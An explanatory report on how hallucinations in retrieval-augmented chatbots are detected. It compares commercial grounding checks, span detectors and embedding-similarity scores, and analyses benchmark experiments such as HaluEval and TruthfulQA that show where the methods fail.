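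Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, makes the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which scores a whole answer against the source texts. Vectara's current documentation, *Hallucination evaluation*, explains the score as a probability. A score of 0.95 suggests a 95% chance that the answer contains no hallucination, and Vectara recommends 0.5 as an initial threshold. An HHEM score of 0.8 suggests that the entire answer is probably supported, while a Ragas score of 0.8 means that one statement in five is not, so a developer who switches from one to the other needs a new threshold.

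Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, a company blog post, gives an example about the film *Boyhood*. The source describes the plot, and the answer adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. The first open version of HHEM scored this answer 0.98, but version 2.1 scored it 0.26. Vectara calls the added sentence a hallucination because the source doesn't name a director or writer. Linklater did direct *Boyhood*, so version 2.1 penalises a sentence that is partly true.

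In Vectara's own 2024 measurements, HHEM took 0.6 seconds to check a source of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) on a consumer graphics card, while Ragas with GPT-4 took up to 35 seconds. Ragas can also use the open version of HHEM to verify each statement, according to the Ragas documentation. That version has about 110 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*. It is small enough to run on an ordinary desktop computer.

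Span detectors mark the exact words in an answer that lack support. Kovács and Recski (2025) trained one, *LettuceDetect*, on RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 model answers in which people had highlighted the unsupported passages. LettuceDetect takes the source, question and answer together as input and estimates the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported. It then joins neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 into a single highlighted span.

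LettuceDetect learns from annotated examples in RAGTruth. In one example, the answer refers to "the highest 75%" of the data, but according to the source, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% from the highest 25%. The human annotators highlighted only the words "the highest 75%". In the bank's answer, LettuceDetect should likewise highlight only "$15". Kovács and Recski report that it checks 30 to 60 answers per second on a single graphics processor. But its output doesn't include the source passage that gives the correct fee, so a reviewer still has to find it.

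### The Amazon, Microsoft and Google services

Many developers use a grounding check from their cloud provider instead of running their own. Amazon's check is part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for applications that use language models. It returns separate scores for grounding and relevance, and the developer can set a threshold for each from 0 to 0.99. If either score is below its threshold, the software can replace the answer with a prepared message or just report the result.

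In one of AWS's banking examples, the source lists 23.99% as the charge for late payment of a credit card bill, but the chatbot gives it as the card's transaction charge. AWS classes the answer as relevant but ungrounded. This is a harder test than an answer with a number that isn't in the source, because the figure does appear there, but for a different fee.

The relevance score is more lenient. AWS scores relevance in chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is. In another banking example, a user asks about the fees for a checking account, and the answer adds the charges for domestic and international transfers. AWS still classes the answer as relevant. The Ragas answer relevance score would probably be lower because of the extra information.

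Amazon offers two versions of the check, called tiers, and the same answer can get different scores from each:

- **Classic** lowers the grounding score for anything that the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. It supports English, French and Spanish.
- **Standard** accepts answers that include reasoning or conversation, and scores differently worded answers with the same meaning more consistently. It supports more languages, but AWS may process the request in another region, which could matter to a bank with rules about where its data goes.

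AWS recommends retesting thresholds after changing tiers, and suggests 0.7 as a starting point for conversational uses of the Standard tier. Classic is the default, so a developer who uses Standard and later updates the settings without naming the tier will switch the check back to Classic, and the thresholds chosen for Standard may no longer be suitable.

Microsoft's check is part of Azure AI Content Safety. According to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, it has a fast mode that returns only "grounded" or "ungrounded", and a slower reasoning mode that explains which parts of the answer lack support. The developer specifies the type of material (medical or general) and the task (summarisation or question answering). The service supports only English.

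Microsoft's service can also rewrite an ungrounded answer to match the source, a feature Microsoft labels a preview. In one of Microsoft's examples, the source dates the Battle of Hastings to 1066, the answer says 1065, and the service corrects it. If the source had the wrong year, the service could have replaced a correct date with a false one. In another example, a customer asks for the current interest rate, and the chatbot says 5%. The source says the rate was 4.5% "as of July 2024", so the service changes the answer to 4.5% and leaves out the date. If the rate had since risen to 5%, the correction would introduce an error. Microsoft advises developers to use the most recent and reliable sources for financial information.

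Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* gives the most detailed rules of the three. It treats each sentence as one claim and counts it as grounded only if the source texts support all of it. "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" is ungrounded because the year is wrong, even though the names are right. The service does not check sentences that need no support, such as "Here is what I found." Its overall score, from 0 to 1, is roughly the share of claims that are grounded. Since one of the three sentences in the bank's answer is wrong, the answer should score about 0.67, compared with 0.8 in Ragas.

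In one of Google's examples, the answer says that James Cameron directed *Titanic* and that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The answer scores 0.54, and its second sentence gets no citation, although Winslet was in the film. Reviewers can follow citations back to the source, but the citations aren't always right. For the sentence "It was released in 1997", Google's sample output cites a passage about the sinking of the ship instead of the passage that gives the release date. Developers can raise the citation threshold, normally 0.6, to get fewer but stronger citations.

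Google Cloud says the service normally responds in under half a second, which is fast enough to check every chatbot answer. The service is part of Vertex AI Search, which Google Cloud's Japanese documentation, *RAG でグラウンディングを確認する*, calls Agent Search.

None of the three companies describes the model that produces its scores in this documentation, so developers can learn how the services behave only by testing them. The research tools are much more open. Es and colleagues published their prompts, and the SummaC, MiniCheck and LettuceDetect models are publicly available. Vectara released HHEM-2.1-Open for anyone to run, but it doesn't explain the "architectural improvements" mentioned in its documentation for the commercial version 2.3.

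### Limits in practice

Many checks limit the length of text they accept. The first version of HHEM could process only 512 tokens, about a page of text, but later versions removed that limit. LettuceDetect processes up to 4,096 tokens, including the question and the answer. Amazon accepts up to 100,000 characters of source text but only 5,000 for the answer. Google accepts up to 200 source texts of 10,000 characters each and recommends dividing long documents into smaller pieces.

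Dividing documents creates a problem when support for a claim is spread across several pieces. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a policy for a free trial:

1. Only the free trial qualifies for the promotional extension.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

A chatbot says that verified new users can extend the free trial once, by seven days. The claim is correct, but it depends on sentences 1, 2 and 4 of the source. If the software compares the claim with only one sentence or two neighbouring sentences at a time, it never has enough information, and the claim appears unsupported. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second pass in which the language model reads the whole source, and in this example it correctly accepts the claim. MiniCheck assumes that a single document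 can support each claim, though a developer can join several documents before running it. Amazon combines all the source texts it receives and evaluates them together.

Splitting the answer can also remove context. For example, "It usually arrives within two days" is unclear without the sentence that identifies "it". Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite such sentences so that they made sense on their own. The rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, and raised the cost of their GPT-4 check from $107 to $161 without improving its accuracy. They still expect rewriting to help when software has to search for the right document first.

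Inferences are difficult to check because some are reasonable and others go too far. Suppose a customer of the invented bank plans to make two overseas transfers, and the chatbot says that they will cost $50 in total. The fee schedule gives only the price of one transfer, so Amazon's Classic tier may give a correct and useful answer a lower score. A more permissive check risks accepting inferences that go too far. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the source discussed whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation and said that the fraternity would need to establish damages. The model's answer stated as a fact that the fraternity could not demonstrate financial harm. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their software can miss such shifts from a tentative statement to a definite one.

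Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. Amazon's relevance check can't reject an answer until it has processed the last chunk, because one relevant chunk is enough to pass the whole response. Amazon warns that a user may receive an entire irrelevant answer before the check marks it as irrelevant. To prevent this, a developer has to hold back the text until the check is complete, which makes the user wait.

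## What text embeddings can and cannot register

An embedding model learns which texts belong together from examples that are not labeled as true or false. A false answer on the right subject can therefore end up about as close to the question as a true one. This is the theoretical case against using similarity scores to find factual errors, although embedding models also learn some facts in training.

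### Contrastive training

Developers usually build embedding models by contrastive training. Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2* describes this training for the model that LangKit uses. The model's developers collected more than a billion pairs of sentences and trained it on batches of 1,024 pairs. The software computes the cosine similarity of every possible sentence pair in a batch, then adjusts the model so that each sentence scores higher with its true partner than with the others.

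Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, give a common form of the quantity that training reduces, the contrastive loss. For one pair it is

L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(s_M/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity of the true pair, s₁ to s_M are the cosines with M unrelated texts, and τ is a fixed number called the temperature. The loss is small when s⁺ is well above the others. Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of unrelated texts grows, minimising it comes down to two goals: partners should lie close together, and embeddings as a whole should spread out evenly. Neither goal involves truth.

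The choice of partners therefore matters a great deal. For *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian language models, the developers generated about 1.2 million pairs by computer, including questions with their answers. They treated two texts as partners if both came from the same underlying material, so a false answer generated from that material would count too. Many of the pairs also share much of their wording.

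Some developers also train on harder examples. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a later training stage whose wrong candidates are texts that a search ranked fairly high for the question. A passage about Sydney might serve as a wrong candidate for a question about Australia's capital, and the model would learn to keep the two apart. But it would learn this only for the questions in its training data and similar ones.

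### Marín's three types

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) uses this account of training to predict which hallucinations a similarity score can detect. Marín divides hallucinations into three types according to where an answer's embedding lies. He defines hallucinations as factually incorrect output, but one of the types is a failure to use the source. Marín calls the area occupied by topically appropriate answers to a question the question's plausibility region.

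The table uses the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and a source passage about Canberra. The first two answers are invented, and the third is Marín's example.

| Type | Example | Position of the embedding | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: unfaithful to the source | "The capital of Australia is a major Australian city." | Closer to the question than to the source | Detectable if the source is available |
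| II: confabulation | "A Rotating Seat Commission picks a new capital each spring." | Outside the plausibility region | Detectable from the direction in which the answer departs from the question |
| III: factual error within the frame | "Sydney" | Inside the plausibility region | Not detectable from the angles between embeddings |

For the first type, Marín proposes the Semantic Grounding Index (SGI):

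SGI = (angle between answer and question) / (angle between answer and source)

An answer that lies 30 degrees from the question and 20 degrees from the source has an SGI of 1.5, while one 15 degrees from the question and 30 degrees from the source has an SGI of 0.5. Supported answers should score above 1 because they take their content from the source, and answers that ignore the source should score below 1.

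Part of this prediction is true by definition, since Marín defines the first type as any answer with an SGI below 1. Researchers need to test how many unsupported answers score below 1. The bank chatbot's answer with the wrong fee would have a high SGI, because it otherwise follows the fee schedule almost word for word.

The second type needs a different measure because the system may have no source document. Marín's Directional Grounding Index (DGI) compares a new answer with a collection of questions and verified answers:

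1. Scale all embeddings to length 1.
2. For each verified pair, subtract the question's embedding q from the answer's embedding r, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives the direction from question to answer.
3. Average these directions and scale the result to length 1. Call it μ.
4. Compute the direction δ for the new question and answer in the same way, and multiply it by μ.

As a formula:

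DGI = δ · μ, where δ = (r − q) / ‖r − q‖

The DGI lies between −1 and 1. Suppose embeddings had only two entries and μ was (0.6, 0.8). An answer with direction (0.8, 0.6) would have a DGI of 0.96, and one with direction (0.8, −0.6) would have a DGI of 0. Marín predicts that the direction from question to answer is roughly the same for verified answers, while confabulated answers have other directions and score lower. A single average direction may not suit every subject, so one variant averages only over the verified pairs whose questions are closest to the new one.

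Neither index should help detect that "Sydney" is wrong. Marín argues that "Sydney" and "Canberra" have the same form, belong to the same topic and fit the question equally well, so contrastive training places them close together. The step from the question to "Sydney" should be statistically indistinguishable from the step to "Canberra".

A seriously wrong answer can have an embedding close to that of a correct one. Marín describes a wrong explanation of a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, that invents a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and compulsory payouts from age 65. Its embedding stays near that of a correct explanation because it uses only ordinary financial language. A wrong explanation of the gene-editing tool CRISPR should be easier to detect if it describes protein folding, because it uses words from another field. By this reasoning, detection depends on how unusual the wording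 is, regardless of how serious the error is.

### Negation and numbers

Small changes in wording can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "Transfers within the country are free" and "Transfers within the country are not free" differ by one word and occur in much the same contexts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that embedding models still struggle with such pairs because they learn what words mean from the surrounding text. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose embedding models fail on even a simple example of negation.

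An embedding may contain a negation even when the similarity score doesn't properly reflect it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that embed both images and text. Adding "not" to a description moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, and the shifts for different descriptions pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62. Yet the cosine between a description and an image still didn't properly reflect the negation. A classifier that took the whole embedding as input might do better than a similarity score, which reduces two embeddings to one number.

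Text embeddings register numerical details poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on a search task that depended on such details. The models' average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. They did best on decimals such as 0.5 and 0.8, with an accuracy of 0.62, and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers.

*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that for 19 of the 24 models tested, the similarity of two numbers' embeddings depended more on how the numbers looked as text than on how close they were in value. If the correct fee is $25, such a model might give an answer of $2,500 a higher similarity score than an answer of $24, because $2,500 contains the same digits as $25.

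### An answer that repeats the prompt

Another argument against prompt-answer similarity is that a reply can get the highest possible score without answering the question. Suppose a customer asks, "What is the fee for an overseas transfer?" and the chatbot repeats the question. However the embedding model was trained, identical texts have identical embeddings, so the cosine similarity is 1.

The argument holds for tools such as LangKit and LLM Guard if they embed both texts in the same way. Some models embed questions and passages differently. Hugging Face's *e5 large* says that E5 users should add "query:" to a question and "passage:" to a text that might answer it. The same sentence therefore has a different embedding with each prefix, and the cosine between the two may be below 1. Marín's indexes also give different results for a repeated question. Its SGI is 0, the lowest possible value,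 because its angle to the question is zero. Its DGI is undefined because there is no direction from a point to itself.

Few chatbots just repeat the question, so the practical concern is whether partial repetition also raises the score. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this on models that search for documents by embedding. One of their 250 questions asked for the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The first of two documents repeated the game's title three times and mentioned its mixed reviews. The second contained a sentence naming the publisher, Ubisoft, surrounded by text about a town in Nigeria. On such pairs, even the best models chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

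The unrelated text put the second document at a disadvantage, so repetition was not the only cause. In a simpler comparison, one document had a sentence containing the answer and the other had a different sentence about the same subject, and the best models gave the first a higher score. Containing an answer therefore affects a document's similarity score, but repetition and exact word matches often affect it more. A chatbot that restates the question before answering would probably score higher because of the restatement.

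### When the facts change

Suppose the bank charged $15 for an overseas transfer until June 30 and $25 from July 1. The answer "An overseas transfer costs $15" was true on the last day of June and false the next day. The texts of the question and answer are the same on both days, so a given embedding model produces the same score, and a check that passed the answer in June will also pass it in July.

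No fixed score computed from the question and answer alone can always track whether the answer is true. This limit applies to every check that reads only those two texts and has no other access to current facts, including a language model acting as judge. Comparing the answer with a source helps only if the source is up to date.

The argument doesn't rule out a score that is right most of the time. Many questions concern stable facts, such as the capital of Australia. For those, a score could in principle distinguish true answers from false ones if the embedding model had learned the facts.

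### Facts absorbed in training

Embedding models do learn some facts, because developers usually start from a language model that has already read a great deal of text. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether this knowledge affects similarity scores. One of their questions asked for Mukul Roy's country of citizenship. They compared the scores of two short passages:

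- "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India."
- "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria."

Of the two passages compared, only the first agrees with the recorded fact. If embeddings registered only topic and form, each passage should score higher about half the time. Across eight models, each tested on 1,000 facts, the passage with the recorded fact scored higher in 62.5% to 94.6% of cases. The largest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding, had the highest rate.

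These results count against a literal reading of Marín's prediction, because the paired passages differ in only one word, just as answers naming Canberra and Sydney would. Marín calls the prediction a working hypothesis and acknowledges that no one has proved it for every contrastively trained model.

But the figures overstate how well a model would do on arbitrary facts. For each model, Avigad and colleagues used only facts for which its word predictions already favoured the recorded answer, 59% to 84% of the candidates. They also drew each alternative from answers to the same kind of question about other subjects, so it could be an unlikely guess, such as Bulgaria for Mukul Roy, rather than a common mistake, such as Sydney for Australia's capital. In Marín's test on common misconceptions, the false answers tended to lie closer to the question than the true ones.

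The models may also score a familiar answer higher even when it doesn't fit the question. Avigad and colleagues compared "Mukul Roy died in India", which doesn't mention citizenship, with the sentence about Bulgarian citizenship. In comparisons of this kind, the passage on the wrong subject scored higher in 36.6% to 65.0% of cases. In another test, where questions had several correct answers, all the models tended to score obscure answers lower than familiar ones.

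This preference becomes a problem when a fact changes. A model that had learned the old fee would score the old answer higher, and Avigad and colleagues warn that such models can bring up outdated information. An embedding model is unlikely to have learned a bank's fees well in any case. The signal should be strongest for famous, stable facts, which a chatbot is least likely to get wrong.

Checking for hallucination is also harder than choosing between two passages, because the check compares a single answer's score with the same threshold for every question. The invented scores below show the difference.

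| Question | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The true answer scores higher than the false one for both questions, so a test on matched pairs would report 100% success. But no threshold separates the true answers from the false ones, because the false answer to question A scores higher than the true answer to question B. The AUROC is 0.75. Differences between questions can easily outweigh a small effect of truth on the score.

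### What a cosine value means

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus warn in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) that cosine values can be arbitrary. They studied simple recommendation systems, which predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying the user's embedding by the item's.

| | User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predicted interest | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
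| Original | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 5 and 1 | 0 |
| Rescaled | (3, 20) | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | 5 and 1 | 0.98 |

Multiplying the second entry of the user's vector by 10 and dividing the second entry of each item's vector by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but by cosine similarity the two items go from unrelated to almost identical. If training could equally well produce either version, the cosine between the items is arbitrary.

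Steck and colleagues proved that cosine similarities can be arbitrary under one way of training linear models, found that another way gives unique values, and expected similar or larger problems in deep networks. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem disappears if every embedding must have length 1 during training, because rescaling single entries would break that rule. Contrastive training of sentence embeddings normally applies this rule. Steck and colleagues had themselves suggested training on cosine similarity as a remedy, so the disagreement is mostly about how widely the warning applies. Bouhsine seems right that it doesn't apply directly to models that normalise embeddings during training, such as those used for whole-text similarity scores.

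BERTScore has a separate weakness because it compares individual words, and many versions do so using embeddings from the language model BERT. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines between BERT embeddings understate the similarity of frequent words. They traced this to how often words occur in the training data.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

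Even when cosines are not arbitrary, the same value can mean different things in different models. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six embedding models on the same 1,379 sentence pairs. People had rated each pair's similarity, and 24.5% of the pairs scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Embedding model | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Rank correlation with human ratings |
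|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 17.5% | 0.81 |
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 26.1% | 0.86 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (used by LangKit) | 26.9% | 0.82 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 (LLM Guard's default) | 41.8% | 0.86 |
| e5-base-v2 | 82.6% | 0.86 |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 0.85 |

The models rank the pairs about equally well, but their scores fall in different parts of the scale. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 under all-mpnet-base-v2 had an average human rating of about 0.76. Under one of the two models at the bottom of the table, pairs with the same cosine had an average rating of 0.19.

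Much of the difference comes from the temperature τ in the contrastive loss. According to *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, a discussion on Hugging Face, E5's developers used 0.01, while the default in the sentence-transformers software is 0.05. At 0.01, a matching text whose cosine is only 0.05 higher than an unrelated text's gets e⁵ (about 148) times as much weight in the loss. At 0.05, the same weight requires a gap of 0.25. A model trained at the lower temperature can therefore meet the training goal even if all its scores are close together.

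E5's scores fall mostly between 0.7 and 1. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, another Hugging Face discussion, a user reports a cosine of 0.79 for "armadillo" and "read". The reply was that only the order of the scores matters. That is enough for a search engine, which ranks documents, but a check that blocks answers below a fixed value depends on the scores themselves. If a developer replaced LLM Guard's default model with E5 and kept the sample code's threshold of 0.5, the scanner would pass almost everything.

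Ragas answer relevance has the same weakness because its last step averages cosines. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, computed it for 715 questions about telecommunications standards. When the system had retrieved the correct passage, the average score was 0.78 with one embedding model, 0.55 with the same model further trained on telecom text, and 0.90 with a third model. The embedding model also selected the passages, so the answers were not identical across the three runs. But the average faithfulness score was 0.91 each time, which suggests that most of the change in answer relevance came from the embedding models' different similarity scales.

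Tacheny calibrates each model by fitting a rising curve that converts its cosines into human similarity ratings. Before calibration, people gave a rating of at least 0.8 to between 29% and 73% of the pairs that scored above 0.8, depending on the model. After calibration, the range was 79% to 86%. A developer could then change embedding models without choosing a new threshold.

The calibrated scale depends on the human ratings used to calibrate it. On two other datasets, whose raters had followed different instructions, the calibrated scores no longer matched the human ratings. A developer who wants to screen chatbot answers would probably need people to rate pairs of prompts and answers. If they judged only similarity, they could still rate "Sydney" as high as "Canberra".

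## Experiments with deliberately false answers

To measure how well a score detects hallucinations, researchers need answers they already know to be good or bad. The quickest way to get bad answers is to make them on purpose. Each of these constructed errors can be paired with a correct answer to the same question. Natural errors, which models make in ordinary use, take more work to collect because someone has to check every answer.

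### HaluEval and TruthfulQA

Many experiments use *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a test set built mostly from constructed errors. Li, Cheng and colleagues took 10,000 questions from an existing dataset. They gave ChatGPT each question with its right answer and a short passage of relevant facts, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". ChatGPT produced two false answers in different ways and then chose the more plausible one. For example, one question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative" and the false one is "Labour Party".

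HaluEval also has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies, and human annotators found naturally occurring hallucinations in 19.5% of them. The experiments described here instead use HaluEval's questions with paired answers.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects that people commonly get wrong, with true and false answers written by people. For example, a false answer might say that the Earth's changing distance from the Sun causes the seasons, while the true answer says that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes them. Both answers are on topic and use similar words, so a score that measures only relevance should fail to tell them apart.

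### A threshold set to catch 95% of hallucinations

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested how many good answers a check would wrongly flag if it had to catch 95% of hallucinations. Here a hallucination is an answer that the source documents don't support. The check averages three scores:

1. one minus the highest cosine similarity between the answer and any source document, using bge-base-en-v1.5, LLM Guard's default embedding model;
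2. one minus the entailment probability of the answer's least supported sentence;
3. the share of the answer's content words that have no similar word in the source.

A high average is suspicious, so the check flags answers that differ from their source and passes those that resemble it.

Sinha chose the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses known cases to reach a chosen detection rate. Suppose a developer has 99 known hallucinations and wants to catch 95% of new ones:

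1. Score the 99 hallucinations and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Multiply 99 + 1 by the share that may escape, 5%, which gives 5.
3. Use the fifth-lowest score as the threshold, and flag every answer that scores at least that high.

The scores of the 99 known hallucinations divide the scale into 100 gaps, and a new hallucination's score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Five gaps lie below the threshold, so the chance of missing it is 5%. This rate holds even if the score is useless, provided that new hallucinations come from the same population as the known ones. But the method doesn't limit the false alarm rate, which depends on how many good answers also score above the threshold.

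Sinha calibrated the check separately for each of four test sets.

| Test set | Source of the hallucinations | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, told to write false answers | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Natural errors by six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Natural errors by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

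The swapped answers were easy to detect because they had little to do with the document, even though Sinha took each one from another question in the same broad field. Good answers scored 0.110 on average and swapped ones 0.493, and the two sets of scores did not overlap. A comparable mistake would be, for example, a bank's chatbot answering a question about transfer fees with its branch opening hours.

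On HaluEval, the average scores were 0.302 for good answers and 0.332 for false ones. About 5% of the false answers looked better supported than every good answer in the test, so the threshold had to drop to 0.060 to meet the detection target, and the check then flagged everything. Lowering the target helped little, since the false alarm rate was still 90% at a detection rate of 81%.

Using a better embedding model or a different score did not solve the problem. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large also had a false alarm rate of 100%, and each of the three scores alone had a rate of at least 98%. A combination of two entailment models did best among these alternatives, with a false alarm rate of 57% at a detection rate of 93%. That is still too many false alarms for most products, but the improvement is large enough to count against Sinha's conclusion that all such methods fail alike.

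An LLM judge raised far fewer false alarms than the embeddings did. Sinha gave GPT-4o mini the source and the answer and asked whether the answer was faithful. The model wrongly flagged 7% of the good answers, but caught only 67% of the false ones. Sinha estimated that embeddings would wrongly flag about 78% of the good answers at the same detection rate. This would be worse than chance, because flagging 67% of all answers at random would wrongly flag only 67% of the good ones.

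ChatGPT wrote the HaluEval hallucinations on instruction, although Sinha describes them as "real". The RAGTruth result is therefore better evidence about ordinary use. It covers answers by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, and the false alarm rate was between 85% and 90% for every type of task and family of models. The test included only 65 good answers, so the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is wide, from 77% to 95%. Even a rate of 77% would make the check unusable as an automatic filter.

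The WikiBio result is much less certain. Annotators found errors in 92% of the 238 biographies, which leaves only about 19 without errors for estimating the false alarm rate. The check classified 91.6% of the biographies correctly, but flagging all of them would have done about as well.

In Sinha's paper, hallucinations had higher average scores than good answers on both datasets, at 0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval. Sinha also says that the WikiBio scores run in the reverse direction from those on HaluEval, but these averages run in the same direction, with a larger gap on WikiBio.

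Sinha uses the supposed reversal to argue that GPT-3 made crude errors, that ChatGPT makes subtle ones, and that detecting errors with embeddings will get harder as models improve. The wider gap on WikiBio fits that argument. But the experiment compares GPT-3's accidental errors with errors that ChatGPT was asked to make, so it can't show how the two models' natural errors differ.

### False answers written by a person

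Marín compared answers with the question instead of the source and treated low similarity as a sign of possible hallucination. He uses "hallucination" for both unfaithful and false answers, but most of these tests pair a true answer with a false one. On HaluEval, the cosine similarity between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.941, compared with about 0.81 for the Semantic Grounding Index and 0.748 for an entailment model. The Semantic Grounding Index compares the answer's distance from the question with its distance from the source.

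Marín suspected that this success came from the way ChatGPT writes when told to make something up. To test this, he used 212 questions in nine fields, including medicine, law, finance and programming. A person wrote one set of false answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote another. For each pair of true and false answers, Marín checked whether the true one had a higher cosine similarity to the question, a test that guessing would pass half the time.

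| Embedding model | False answers by a person | False answers by Claude | HaluEval sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 69.3% | 72.6% | 95.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78.3% | 75.9% | 97.2% |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 71.7% | 73.1% | 96.6% |
| gte-small | 69.3% | 73.6% | 88.4% |

Every model did much worse on the new questions than on HaluEval. Claude's false answers were about as hard to detect as the person's, so false answers aren't easy to spot just because an AI wrote them. Something more specific to HaluEval probably makes its false answers easier to detect.

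An entailment model picked out only 57.5% of the person's false answers. Marín ran this comparison without source documents, so the result doesn't measure how well entailment works as a grounding check. Without the fee schedule, for example, an entailment model has no basis for rejecting a wrong fee.

The cosine results were above chance, but the margins were small. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the model used by LangKit, the true answer's cosine was on average only 0.044 higher than the false answer's. On HaluEval the average difference was 0.409. When the same threshold is applied to every answer, variation in scores between questions can easily hide a gap of 0.044.

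Detection also depended heavily on the subject. The detection rate was 57% for answers that follow a template, such as contract clauses or computer code, and 88% for answers that explain how something works. According to Marín, this is because a false clause keeps the standard wording and changes one detail, while a false explanation tends to bring in vocabulary from a neighbouring field. A bank's answer about a fee is closer to a template answer.

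One person, who was not an expert in these fields, wrote all 212 false answers, so the results may partly reflect that person's vocabulary and idea of a plausible mistake. Six of the nine fields had fewer than 15 questions each, so the figures for individual fields are very uncertain. Marín presents the set as a starting point and says that 69% to 78% is not a limit on how well the method would work in a deployed system.

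The January 2026 version of the paper used a smaller set of 142 questions and reported much better results. The Directional Grounding Index, which flags answers that depart from the question in an unusual direction, reached an AUROC of 0.96. Some of the false answers were outlandish, such as the claim that FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control". Claude wrote the true answers and a person wrote the false ones, so the score may also reflect differences between the two writers.

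Marín tried the same index on three sets of natural errors marked by people, again counting a low value as suspicious:

- On 900 claims from ExpertQA, which covers 32 specialist fields, its AUROC was 0.243 higher than the entailment model's. The entailment model scored 0.452, so the index scored about 0.70.
- On 81 passages from FELM, a set of factuality labels, the two methods performed about equally.
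- On 102 sentences from WikiBio, the index scored 0.131 lower than the entailment model.

According to Marín, the index lost the comparison on WikiBio because annotators marked any wrong detail, including a wrong date in an otherwise ordinary sentence, and his theory predicts that embeddings will miss such errors. This explanation is plausible, but he offers it as an interpretation of the results. A stronger test would sort the errors by type before comparing the scores.

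### Why true answers looked worse on TruthfulQA

On TruthfulQA, both similarity and entailment favoured the false answers. Marín again counted low similarity to the question, or weak entailment, as suspicious.

| Method | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.311 |
| Cosine between question and answer | 0.365 |
| Directional Grounding Index | 0.535 |
| Classifier trained on the embeddings | 0.731 |

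The cosine's AUROC was below 0.5, so a developer who blocked the answers least similar to their questions would tend to block true answers rather than false ones. The directional index was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

The trained classifier's success seems to contradict the theory that embeddings can't separate such answers, but Marín attributes it to writing style. True answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more cautious than false ones. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) supports this explanation with an audit of 15 datasets. The audit used six simple features of an answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and how varied its words are. A classifier given only these features, without the question, reached an AUROC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA, close to the 0.731 of Marín's classifier.

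Negation was the strongest clue. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The audit used a two-answer version of TruthfulQA. Its creators had tried to avoid such clues by choosing false answers similar in format and length to the true ones where possible, according to *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*. Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of the original 790 and lowered the six-feature classifier's AUROC to 0.528.

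### Two opposite results on HaluEval

On HaluEval, Sinha reported a false alarm rate of 100% and Marín reported an AUROC of 0.941. The two experiments compared different texts and used different measures of success.

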